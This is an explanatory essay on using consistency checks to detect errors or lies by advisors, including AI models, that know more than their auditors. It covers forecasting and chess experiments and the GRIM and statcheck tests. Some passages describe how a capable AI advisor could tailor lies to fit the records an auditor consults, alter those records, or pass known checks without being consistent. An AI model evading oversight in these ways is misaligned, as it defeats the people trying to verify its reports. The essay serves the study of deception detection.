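# Consistency checks as a way to catch lies by advisors more capable than their auditors

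## Advisors, auditors and what a consistency check can show

A consistency check tests whether several statements can all be true together. The auditor does not need to know which statements are true, so the check is useful to people who have to rely on someone better informed. Tax agencies, prosecutors and investigators of scientific fraud use such checks, and AI researchers now run them on language models. The main difficulty with using a check to catch liars is that it can expose an error without showing whether anyone lied.

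Suppose an investor hires a geologist to assess a gold deposit. In March the geologist writes that no drill hole on the site goes deeper than 200 metres. In April the geologist reports the gold content of a rock sample from 280 metres down on the same site. The investor cannot judge whether the gold content is plausible, but can see without knowing any geology that the two reports conflict, because a sample cannot come from deeper than the drill went.

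The geologist here is the advisor, meaning the person, firm or AI model whose statements someone is checking. The investor is the auditor, who checks those statements and knows less about the subject than the advisor. Unlike an auditor in accounting, an auditor in this sense needs no professional training. Ground truth is the correct answer, here the real gold content of the rock, and the auditor usually does not have it. The auditor may still have an outside record, meaning evidence on the same matter that the advisor did not produce and cannot alter. An example is the drilling contractor's accounts, if the contractor bills by the metre.

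A lie is a statement its maker believes to be false, while a mistake is a false statement its maker believes. Philosophers have not settled on a single definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, which finds numerous problems with the dictionary's "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive". The definition used here is close to the one Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* gives as typical. Under this definition, a lie can be true by accident. If a geologist thinks a rock is barren but reports that it holds gold, and it turns out to hold gold, the geologist has lied, but no test for falsehood will detect the lie.

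The definition also leaves out motive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They distinguish it from error and from cases where a model outputs something it "knows" to be false without aiming to mislead anyone. A consistency check uses only the statements, so it cannot distinguish one motive from another.

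Clients have long depended on experts they could not judge. By late 2026, the developers and users of AI models were in the same position in a growing number of subjects. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A week later, mathematicians were still struggling to understand it (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), but nobody had to take Claude's word that it was correct, because proof checkers had gone through all of it.

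There is no proof checker for most advice. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic AI was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. A general physician who supervises such a system is in roughly the same position as the investor with the geologist. The physician can check whether the system's answers are consistent with each other and with the patient's records, but often cannot tell whether the diagnosis is right.

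### Why a check might catch a liar

Keeping a false story consistent takes work. An honest geologist can answer a follow-up question by remembering what happened or looking it up, while a lying one has to remember the lie and work out what else would be true if it were. Psychologists call this extra demand cognitive load. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, a survey of ways to catch people who feign illness, lists the signs to expect if lying is harder: slower answers, and more hesitation and inconsistency on logically related questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, suggest that their tests for AI models could one day detect lies for the same reason. They present this as an assumption, and in their own experiments they look for errors rather than lies.

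If liars make mistakes because lying takes effort, more capable liars should make fewer. The evidence on people is mixed. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* describes an experiment in which participants recounted an event from a mock crime, some of them in reverse order. Police officers who heard the accounts told true ones from false ones in up to 87% of cases, but that is a best case, under a procedure meant to strain memory. In another experiment, people with larger working memories came across as more reliable, while other results show no link between working memory and lying well. People's memories differ far less from one another than from that of an advisor program that can reread all its earlier answers before it writes the next one. Only experiments on such advisors can settle whether they still contradict themselves under questioning.

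A liar may also not know what honest reports look like. In *The Difficulty of Faking Data*, the mathematician Ted Hill describes a homework assignment in which beginning probability students either toss a coin 200 times and record the results or make the results up. The next day he glances at the lists and picks out nearly all the fakes. The faked lists don't contradict themselves, but they rarely contain a run of six heads or six tails, which a real sequence of 200 tosses very probably does. Students leave out such runs because they don't look random to them.

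Scientists who invent data can fail in the same way. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution* explains that fabricators have to get the leading digits right, since these carry the size of the effect, but tend to give the last digits little thought. Even people told to make up evenly spread digits often cannot do it. A computer can do it in one line of code, so a capable advisor could probably avoid this mistake easily if it knew which property the auditor would examine. But honest data have many properties, and it is unclear whether a liar who knows the subject better than the auditor can reproduce all the relevant ones or only those in the textbooks.

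Auditors can also check claims against records that a liar does not control. One of ORI's cases concerned a notebook that mixed real and invented counts of radioactivity. Tapes from the counting machine supported the real counts. For the invented ones, the radioactive spots had never been cut out of the experimental sheets, so no machine could have counted them. The last digits of the invented counts were also suspiciously uneven, but investigators needed the physical evidence to know which counts to compare. The tapes and sheets would have exposed the fabrication even if the digits had looked genuine.

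Capability seems to help a liar least when the auditor checks claims against outside records, since being clever does not change what a contractor has already written in an account book. But a capable advisor can guess which records the auditor will consult and tell only lies that fit them. An AI model with access to a company's computers might also be able to change the records, which would then no longer be independent of the advisor. The auditor may also need help understanding the records, and the advisor is the obvious source of that help.

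### From a conflict to a lie

After comparing the March letter with the April report, the investor might conclude that the two statements conflict, that at least one of them is false, and that the geologist lied. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but each requires more evidence than the one before it.

The two statements may not actually conflict. Drillers often bore at an angle, and a geologist may give a sample's position as the distance along the hole. A hole 280 metres long, drilled at 45 degrees, ends about 198 metres below the surface. If the March letter used vertical depth and the April report used distance along the hole, both statements are true. Both are also true if the contractor drilled a new hole between the letter and the report. The investor therefore has to find out whether the statements use the same measure and refer to the same date, which does take a little geology.

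If the geologist confirms that both figures are vertical depths and that nobody has drilled since March, logic alone shows that at least one statement is false, but the investor still does not know which. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. The forecaster must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since a team cannot win without doing so. If the second number is lower, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but comparing them does not show which. In the mining case, the contractor's accounts might show which statement is false.

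A false statement may be a mistake rather than a lie. The geologist could have misread a drilling log, or an assistant could have typed 280 for 180. To call it a lie, the investor needs evidence of what the geologist believed when writing it, such as an earlier email from the contractor giving the correct depth, with a reply from the geologist. This evidence is harder to get for AI models, partly because, as Smith and colleagues argue, a prompt can change what a model appears to believe from one conversation to the next.

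American perjury law also distinguishes between proving that someone contradicted themselves and proving that they lied. Under the older of two federal statutes, a prosecutor who wants to prove a sworn statement false generally needs two witnesses, or one witness and independent evidence, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes* explains. In 1970 Congress added another route, in the U.S. Code's *False declarations before grand jury or court*. If a person knowingly makes two material statements under oath, and they contradict each other so completely that one must be false, the prosecutor can rely on the contradiction instead of a second witness and need not prove which statement is false. The accused still has a defence if they believed each statement when they made it. This protects someone who swore to one thing, learned it was wrong and then swore to the opposite.

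Even in court, it can be difficult to establish that two statements contradict each other. Quillin Porter, who ran investment clubs, pleaded guilty to fraud over newsletters that misled the members. In 1989 Porter told a grand jury about being responsible for preparing a monthly newsletter, falsifying information in it and sending it out. At a 1992 hearing, while trying to undo the fraud sentence, Porter denied having mailed the newsletters and claimed not to know who had mailed or "generated" them. A jury found the two accounts irreconcilable and convicted Porter of perjury, and Porter was sentenced to 21 months.

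In *United States v. Porter* (1993), the Eighth Circuit threw out Porter's conviction. A former employee had testified that the staff typed the newsletters, put them in envelopes and took them to the post office on Porter's instructions, so Porter could have been responsible for the newsletters without physically mailing any. The judges called the later answers vague and evasive, but they held that two statements contradict each other only if they cannot both be true, and that it is the questioner's job to pin the witness down. One judge agreed "reluctantly", noting that people use "send" and "mail" interchangeably and that the case would not have arisen if the prosecutor had then asked whether Porter *sent* the newsletters.

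Porter escaped by exploiting the difference between two everyday words. A geologist can do the same with "depth", "grade" and "reserve", and an auditor who doesn't know the subject will struggle to notice when one of these terms changes meaning between March and April. The auditor may also see contradictions where none exist, and may accept a technical excuse that an expert would reject.

### How to score a check

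The standard in *Porter* suits a criminal conviction. An auditor who only wants to know where to look harder can act on weaker evidence. Many of the most useful checks pick out reports that would be unusual if they were honest, without proving a contradiction. The value of these checks depends on how often they are right.

To build such a test, Hill looks for a property that true data are highly likely to have and fabricated data are highly unlikely to have. The test's false positive rate, the share of honest reports it wrongly flags, depends on how often true data lack that property. If Hill flagged every list without a run of six, the rate would be about 3.5%, because that is how often 200 real tosses fail to produce one. The test's sensitivity, the share of dishonest reports it flags, depends on how often fabricated data lack the property.

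The base rate is the share of tested reports that are dishonest. When it is low, even a very accurate test can flag mostly honest reports. In Hill's example, 1% of a population uses drugs, and a test is right 98% of the time for both users and non-users. Someone who tests positive is still more than twice as likely to be a non-user as a user.

Studies of AI models mostly report two other figures, AUROC and balanced accuracy. Many detectors score how suspicious each answer is instead of giving a yes or no. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers judged honest, and guessing scores 0.5 here too. It is harder to inflate than plain accuracy. If one answer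 in a hundred is a lie, a detector that calls every answer honest is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

All of these figures except the base rate depend on whose lies and whose honest answers went into the trial. Hill's students had not heard about runs of six. If they had, they could have written one into every fake list, and the test's sensitivity would have dropped to zero while its false positive rate stayed at 3.5%.

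## How a check exposes an error without knowing the right answer

An auditor can sometimes prove that an advisor has made an error without knowing the right answer. Fluri and colleagues describe a general method. The auditor starts with several questions that stand in some relation P, for example that one is the negation of the other. If P holds, the right answers must stand in some relation Q, for example that the two probabilities add up to 100%. The auditor asks the advisor each question separately and checks whether the answers satisfy Q. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong.

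In the example of the investor and the geologist, P is that both reports describe the same site on the same date and use the same measure of depth. Q is that no sample comes from deeper than the deepest hole. The investor can check Q without knowing any geology, but would need some to check P.

### Sound but incomplete

A check is sound if every violation it reports is a real error, and complete if it finds every error. Fluri and colleagues aim for soundness and accept that they will miss errors.

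A geologist who overstates every depth by a tenth will never report a sample from below the bottom of a hole, so comparing the geologist's statements with each other will not reveal the error. An error that does cause contradictions can still go unnoticed, because the auditor can try only a few of the possible questions. One violation proves that a model is inconsistent, but proving that it is consistent would require ruling out violations on every possible input, which is computationally hard for most rules.

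Soundness is easier to get, but only if P really holds. Fluri and colleagues used GPT-4 to reword forecasting questions and then checked the results by hand. In one set they published, a question asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050, while a supposedly equivalent version asks about 100 casualties, a word that in military use includes the wounded. A forecaster who gives the second question a higher probability has read it correctly, but the check counts this as a violation, the same problem the prosecutor had with "send" and "mail".

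Honest answers can also break Q when a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. If a respected advisor tells the public that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. The same advisor could privately give a lower probability of failure if nobody else hears the warning, and both answers could be right. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle such cases.

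### Four rules for a forecaster

Forecasts suit this kind of test because nobody can look up the right answer. Fluri and colleagues assembled 380 forecasting questions, mostly from an existing dataset. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models since replaced by newer ones, on a total of 1,220 variants of these questions. They scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

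The negation rule requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 must give a 90% chance that they will hold half or fewer. If the second answer is 65%, the two add up to 0.75, so the violation is 0.25.

Under the paraphrase rule, the score is the widest gap between answers to four wordings of one question. A forecaster who answers 30%, 35%, 32% and 55% scores 0.25.

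The monotonicity check applies to quantities that can move in only one direction. The men's 100-metre record cannot get slower, so forecasts of the record for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 must never rise. The violation score is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the order of the forecasts and the order they should have. Suppose the forecasts are 9.58, 9.55, 9.56, 9.50 and 9.48 seconds. The second and third are the wrong way round, so ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.05. The forecasts cannot all be right, but the violation is well short of a strong one.

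An auditor can calculate the chance that events A and B both happen as either Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) or Pr(B) × Pr(A given B). By Bayes' rule, the two results must be equal. Let A be a party winning the US presidency and B the same party winning the popular vote. If a forecaster gives A a 50% chance and B given A a 60% chance, the chance of both is 30%. If the forecaster also gives B a 40% chance and A given B a 90% chance, the chance of both is 36%. The inconsistency score is the square root of the difference, here √0.06, or about 0.24.

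| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 except on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that more complex checks could keep exposing failures as models improve. But the scoring probably accounts for part of the difference. Because of the square root, a gap of just over 4 percentage points counts as a strong violation under Bayes' rule, while the threshold under the negation rule is over 20.

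Many of the failures were simple mistakes. GPT-3.5 sometimes overlooked the word "not", and sometimes reasoned correctly about the negated question but then gave the probability of the original event. Random variation accounted for fewer failures. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same question four times, only 6% of the sets of answers showed a strong gap, compared with about 30% when the wording changed.

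The method also works where people disagree about the right answer, as long as they agree on how some answers should rank. For example, a worse criminal record should not improve a suspect's chance of bail. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects, along with ten altered versions of each, half of them milder and half more serious. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the real record but granted it, or was undecided, on a worse one. They suggest that violations were rarer here because each record held only a few facts, so the model could apply a simple rule. Passing the test does not show that the rule is a good one, since a judge who refused everyone bail would also pass.

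### Betting against the forecaster

Scores are hard to compare between rules, as the Bayes' rule figures show. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure all violations in one unit, money. They treat a forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculate how much a trader could be certain of winning.

Suppose a forecaster gives the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance each of winning the same presidential election. A ticket that pays $1 if the Democrat wins is then worth 60 cents to the forecaster, and so is a ticket on the Republican. A trader sells the forecaster one of each and collects $1.20. At most one candidate can win, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents, without needing to know anything else about politics.

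If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat this forever and make unlimited profit from even the smallest inconsistency. Paleka and colleagues therefore let the price change as the trader bets. Moving a price from p to r earns the trader ln(r/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. In the election example, the trader does best by pushing both prices down from 60% to 50%. This loses 18.2 cents on the candidate who wins and gains 22.3 cents on the one who loses, for a profit of 4.1 cents whichever of the two wins. If a third candidate wins, the trader makes about 45 cents from the two bets combined.

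For an event and its opposite, with stated probabilities p and q, the guaranteed profit is −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)). It is zero exactly when p and q add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed profit of 1 cent or more as a failure. A trader could make 1 cent from answers of 50% and 60%. Answers of 89% and 1% are also ten points away from adding up to 100%, but a trader could make 5.7 cents from them, because the measure gives more weight to errors near certainty.

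A contradiction also puts a lower limit on the size of the error. The right probabilities for the two candidates add up to at most 100% and the forecaster's add up to 120%, so at least one forecast is at least 10 points too high. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that any set of contradictory forecasts gives such a limit. If prices stay fixed and the trader may stake one dollar in total, the guaranteed profit equals the smallest error that the worst forecast in the set could have.

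In one example, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock would fall slightly the next day, a 38.33% chance that it would rise slightly, and an 81.67% chance that it would do one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader could lock in 1.1 cents per $1 contract by buying the first two and selling the third, so at least one of the three probabilities is off by 1.1 points or more. The calculation sets no upper limit on the errors, and all three probabilities could be off by 30 points or more.

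### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Inconsistency would be more useful to an auditor if it also showed which advisors are often wrong. Paleka and colleagues tested whether it does, using questions whose outcomes were available to them but not to the models. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't.

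More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions drawn from news articles. A second measure, based on statistical hypothesis tests, correlated with the Brier score at 0.85 and 0.66. However, the group of forecasters was small, and the correlations may partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to do better on most tasks. Errors on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the profit measure.

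The most informative rule compares the chance of two events both happening with the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Consistency on this rule correlated with accuracy at 0.71 on the news questions and 0.92 on the other question set. For negation, the correlations were −0.36 and 0.60, so forecasters with more negation violations were, if anything, more accurate on the news questions.

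Later work has found the same overall tendency. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about stock returns and found a correlation of 0.91 between the models' rankings by consistency and by accuracy. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared answers from the same model, so its results can't be explained by better models being better at everything. In all seven models tested, answers with larger inconsistencies were further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash notes that part of this is automatic, since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

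Making a forecaster consistent does much less for its accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, November 2026) adjusted contradictory forecasts from GPT-5.1 to the nearest consistent set. This removed every violation of the rules they tested but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When a language model without special training reconciled the forecasts instead, the violations again disappeared, but the Brier score got 4% worse.

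Yuan and colleagues got better results with a model they trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast before reconciling the forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when they withheld the reasoning. This makes sense, because a contradiction does not show which answer is wrong. An auditor who wants to correct the error, and not just detect it, needs other evidence about which answer to believe.

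### Errors in a superhuman chess program

Forecasting models in 2023 were worse than good human forecasters, so finding errors in them was not very surprising. Fluri and colleagues then tested Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program that is better than any human player. Leela scores each position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. A beginner who cannot tell whether a score is right can often still tell that two positions should have the same score.

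If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation. Swapping the two sides' pieces along with whose turn it is should not change it either. Rotating or reflecting the board should also make no difference if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Finally, the evaluation should stay about the same after the program plays the move it recommends. Very small changes don't count as errors here, because the outcome becomes more certain as a game goes on.

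Fluri and colleagues ran three of these checks on 400,000 positions from master-level games. For rotations and reflections, they generated 200,000 artificial positions because boards with many pieces and no pawns are rare in real games. The table shows the share of positions where two scores that should have matched differed by more than each threshold.

| Change to the position | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
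|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Play the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large errors were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After the move, it put the chance at zero because White could now force checkmate. Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, also failed all four checks on some positions.

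Leela gets stronger if it examines more continuations before scoring a position. Fluri and colleagues increased this search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 steps, and repeated the recommended-move check. Failures fell by a factor of 3 at the lowest threshold and about 6.6 at the 0.25 threshold. The stronger program still made errors that a beginner could recognise, but an auditor would find it hard to catch them by picking positions at random.

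An auditor can search for large inconsistencies instead of sampling positions at random. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions with the largest gaps, swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes and tests the results. Under random sampling, about 0.01% of positions had gaps above 0.75. Three runs of the algorithm raised this to between 0.08% and 0.2%. The algorithm requires no chess knowledge beyond the rules, so an auditor can look for the advisor's worst errors without becoming an expert.

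An auditor who can see inside the model can search even more efficiently. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues used a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact from a case rarely changed the prediction. They then looked up which fact the model gave the most weight and reworded only that one, which reversed half of the model's original predictions of no violation.

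### What recent models get wrong

In 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini still failed the negation check on 58% of the website questions in the study by Paleka and colleagues. By October 2026, the best models passed such simple checks almost every time. Potash asked seven models for the probability of each possible explanation of some evidence, using a separate conversation for each explanation, and the probabilities typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%.

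Potash found more failures on questions where the model must first infer something it hasn't been told. In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and some sources are more careful than others. One newspaper's track record implies a 25.8% chance that it is careful. The chance of closure is 11.4% if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall chance must be the weighted average, 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked each model for the overall chance and, separately, for the numbers that go into the average.

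On items like these, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own weighted averages by a mean of less than two percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 had larger inconsistencies, which remained when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning did not help. The two most consistent models wrote the least before answering, and a model's answers were no more consistent when a question's wording led it to reason for longer.

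Negation still leads models to answer inconsistently outside forecasting. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered consistently on 86.6% of sets of reworded logic questions, but on only 50% of those with nested negations. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models changed their answer only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time when a question was negated.

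It is less clear whether consistency improves steadily with model size. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable models revise their probabilities more closely in line with Bayes' theorem. But *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) finds cases in which smaller models more often followed the rule that a broad claim must be at least as likely as a specific fact that implies it. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a more capable advisor will pass any particular check.

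### Passing one check

Fluri and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by instructing it to write out the opposite of each question before answering and to make sure the two probabilities added up to 1. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and Bayes' rule violations from 58.8% to 68.6%.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to pass one check without becoming more consistent in general, but not that fixing one kind of inconsistency causes another. The rise in paraphrase violations amounts to five more questions out of 104. When Fluri and colleagues repeated the experiment with a setting that makes the model's answers more random, paraphrase violations fell from 14.4% to 9.6%. Only the improvement on negation appeared both times.

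Paleka and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. They built a forecaster that asks itself related questions and adjusts its answers until a trader can no longer profit when they break one chosen rule. This made it more consistent on that rule, but did not reliably make it more consistent on the others or more accurate. They point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. They expect it to be hard to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world, and suggest choosing checks at random so that a forecaster cannot prepare for a known list.

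In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model by rewarding accurate, well-calibrated forecasts, and its forecasts also became more consistent. Together with the results of Yuan and colleagues, this suggests that making a model more accurate is more likely to improve its consistency than the reverse. Rewarding consistency itself also risks rewarding false stories that are consistent.

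An auditor who wants to find contradictions should ask each question in a separate conversation and make sure the advisor cannot look up its earlier answers. Andrews and Sarkar normally did this with their 14 questions about a stock. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B, one of the most consistent models they tested, all 14 at once, the inconsistencies almost vanished. The model could see every answer it had to reconcile. Keeping the answers separate is easy with a model that has no memory between conversations, but harder with a human expert or an AI agent that keeps notes.

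### Errors and lies

None of these experiments involved an advisor that was trying to deceive anyone. Leela's errors about rook moves and GPT-3.5's failure to account for the word "not" were unintentional. Using such checks to catch lies still depends on the assumption that the truth is easier to keep consistent than lies are.

For an auditor who is looking for lies, every contradiction between honest answers is a false positive. If honest answers from o1-mini failed the negation check more than half the time, an auditor could learn almost nothing about the model's honesty from a failure. The best models of late 2026 rarely fail such simple checks, so a failure by one of them would be more suspicious. But the abilities that keep an honest model's answers consistent could also help a dishonest model keep its lies consistent, and the check would then catch fewer lies as well as produce fewer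 false positives.

Andrews and Sarkar add that a model's stated probabilities may not match what it believes, if it has beliefs in any meaningful sense. Their measure applies only to the model's answers.

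## Checking whether reported numbers are arithmetically possible

Many scientists are known to have lied in their papers, which are full of averages and other statistics that have to be consistent with one another. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have developed several tests for inconsistencies that use only what a paper reports.

### The GRIM test

Suppose 20 people rate a film from 1 to 7 in whole numbers. Their ratings must add up to a whole number, and the mean is that total divided by 20, so it has to be a multiple of 0.05. A total of 63 gives a mean of 3.15 and a total of 64 gives 3.20. If a paper reports a mean of 3.16, no set of 20 ratings could have produced it.

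Nick Brown and James Heathers turned this observation into a check in *The GRIM Test* (2017). GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) sets out the steps. The auditor multiplies the reported mean by the number of people (3.16 × 20 = 63.2), rounds the result to a whole number (63) and divides by the number of people again (63 ÷ 20 = 3.15). If the answer, rounded to the same number of decimals, differs from the reported mean, the paper fails the check.

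The GRIM test gets weaker as the group gets larger. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 two-decimal endings, from .00 to .99, can occur. Someone who makes up a mean therefore has about a 20% chance of picking a possible one, and a chance below 1% of doing so three times in a row. With 80 people, the chance of picking a possible mean rises to about 80%. With 100 people, the possible means are 0.01 apart, so every two-decimal mean passes. The same happens with smaller groups if each person's score is an average. For example, 20 people who answer five questions each give 100 answers, so GRIM can't rule out any two-decimal mean.

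Honest papers can fail this check too. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the researchers may have divided by 19, and answers that add up to 60 would then give a mean of 3.16. A failure shows that the mean, the number of people or the description of the scale is wrong, but not which one.

### Standard deviations, datasets and p-values

Anaya's GRIMMER test extends the idea to the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. The reasoning is easiest to see with the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Suppose a paper reports that five people gave whole-number answers with a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.2. The answers must add up to 5. The variance equals the average of the squared answers minus the square of the mean, so the squares must average 1.2 and add up to 6. A whole number and its square are either both odd or both even,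 so the two totals must be too. Since 5 is odd and 6 is even, no five whole-number answers can have this mean and variance.

Each number looks fine separately, because five people can have a mean of 1.0, and a variance that rounds to 0.2 is possible with other means. Anaya had a computer list the permitted combinations for groups of up to 99 people. Allard later published a version of the check that does not need these long calculations.

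SPRITE, another tool by Heathers and colleagues, works backwards from a reported mean and standard deviation to sets of answers that could have produced them. It starts with a set that has the right mean, then raises some answers and lowers others until the standard deviation matches too. SPRITE finds only some of the possible sets, but a newer tool called CLOSURE, which RDocumentation's *unsum* describes, lists all of them. Suppose 20 ratings of a film, from 1 to 7, have a mean of 1.30 and a sample standard deviation of 1.34. Only one set of ratings fits, in which nineteen people answered 1 and one answered 7. These ratings are possible, but they would be strange in a paper that said everyone mildly disliked the film. In less clear-cut cases, the auditor needs to know something about the subject to judge whether any of the possible datasets is believable.

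The program statcheck recalculates p-values. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below .05. LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018) gives the example of a t-test, a common way to compare two averages, with 58 degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and a test statistic of 1.91. The researchers report a p-value below .05, but those numbers give a p-value of .06, so the result is not significant. Here too there can be an innocent explanation. If the researchers had decided to look for an effect in one direction only, the p-value would be about .03 and their report would be right.

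### Mostly typing errors

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and found 71 that they could test with GRIM. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained more than one. The figures for statcheck are similar. According to the LSE article, about half of psychology papers contain at least one p-value that doesn't match the other numbers, and in one in eight the error may have changed the conclusion. Most of the discrepancies are small and probably come from copying mistakes.

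Fraud is much rarer than that. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data* (Crone, 2025) cites estimates that 1.9% of journal articles use fabricated (invented) data and 3.3% use falsified (altered) data. If 5% of papers were fraudulent, and all of them failed a test that half of honest papers also failed, about nine in ten of the failing papers would be honest.

To find out what had gone wrong, Brown and Heathers requested the data behind 21 articles. They received nine datasets and confirmed a reporting error in all nine. The other 12 requests went unanswered or drew replies that bordered on hostile. Two of these replies were identically worded, although the articles had no authors in common. The nine confirmed cases probably make the failures look more innocent than they were, since a researcher who has invented data has a good reason not to share them.

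Brown later obtained the data for one of the missing articles through a colleague, and describes the result in *From the GRIM archive* (2025), on the blog steamtraen. The article, *A bad taste in the mouth* by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011), reports that people judged moral transgressions more harshly after a bitter drink than after a sweet drink or water. Seven of the 12 means in one of its tables were impossible for the reported group sizes. For example, the sweet group, reported as 18 people, had a mean of 1.76, but the nearest possible mean for 18 people is 1.78. The data showed that Eskine and his colleagues had swapped two group sizes. The sweet group had 21 people and the water group had 18, and with those sizes all the means were possible.

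The typing error explained every GRIM failure, but Brown now had the data and saw that the researchers had also asked people how appalling they found each transgression. The article doesn't mention this question. The main effect had a p-value of .002 for the question they reported and .091 for the one they left out. Oddly, among conservatives who had the bitter drink, people who condemned one transgression also seemed no more likely to condemn the next. That group had only six people, so this could be chance. Brown does not accuse anyone of fraud and asks whether the lead author has an explanation.

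### Papers known to contain fabricated data

In a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Crone tested whether fraudulent papers fail these checks more often than others. The Retraction Watch database of withdrawn papers listed 82 articles in psychology journals that were retracted for fabricated or falsified data. Crone found the full text of 77 and dropped seven that were not about psychology. For comparison, Crone collected 366 articles that used similar methods, mostly from the same journals and years.

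Not every paper contained numbers suitable for every test. GRIM was applicable to 1,427 means from 39 retracted and 64 comparison papers, and statcheck found p-values in 34 retracted and 195 comparison papers. The table classes a p-value error as major if it moves the result across the significance threshold and minor otherwise.

| Crone's results | Retracted papers | Comparison papers |
|---|---|---|
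| Means that passed GRIM | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Means and standard deviations that passed GRIMMER | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Papers with at least one minor p-value error | 55.8% | 66.2% |
| Papers with at least one major p-value error | 17.6% | 25.1% |
| Median effect size | 0.95 | 0.57 |

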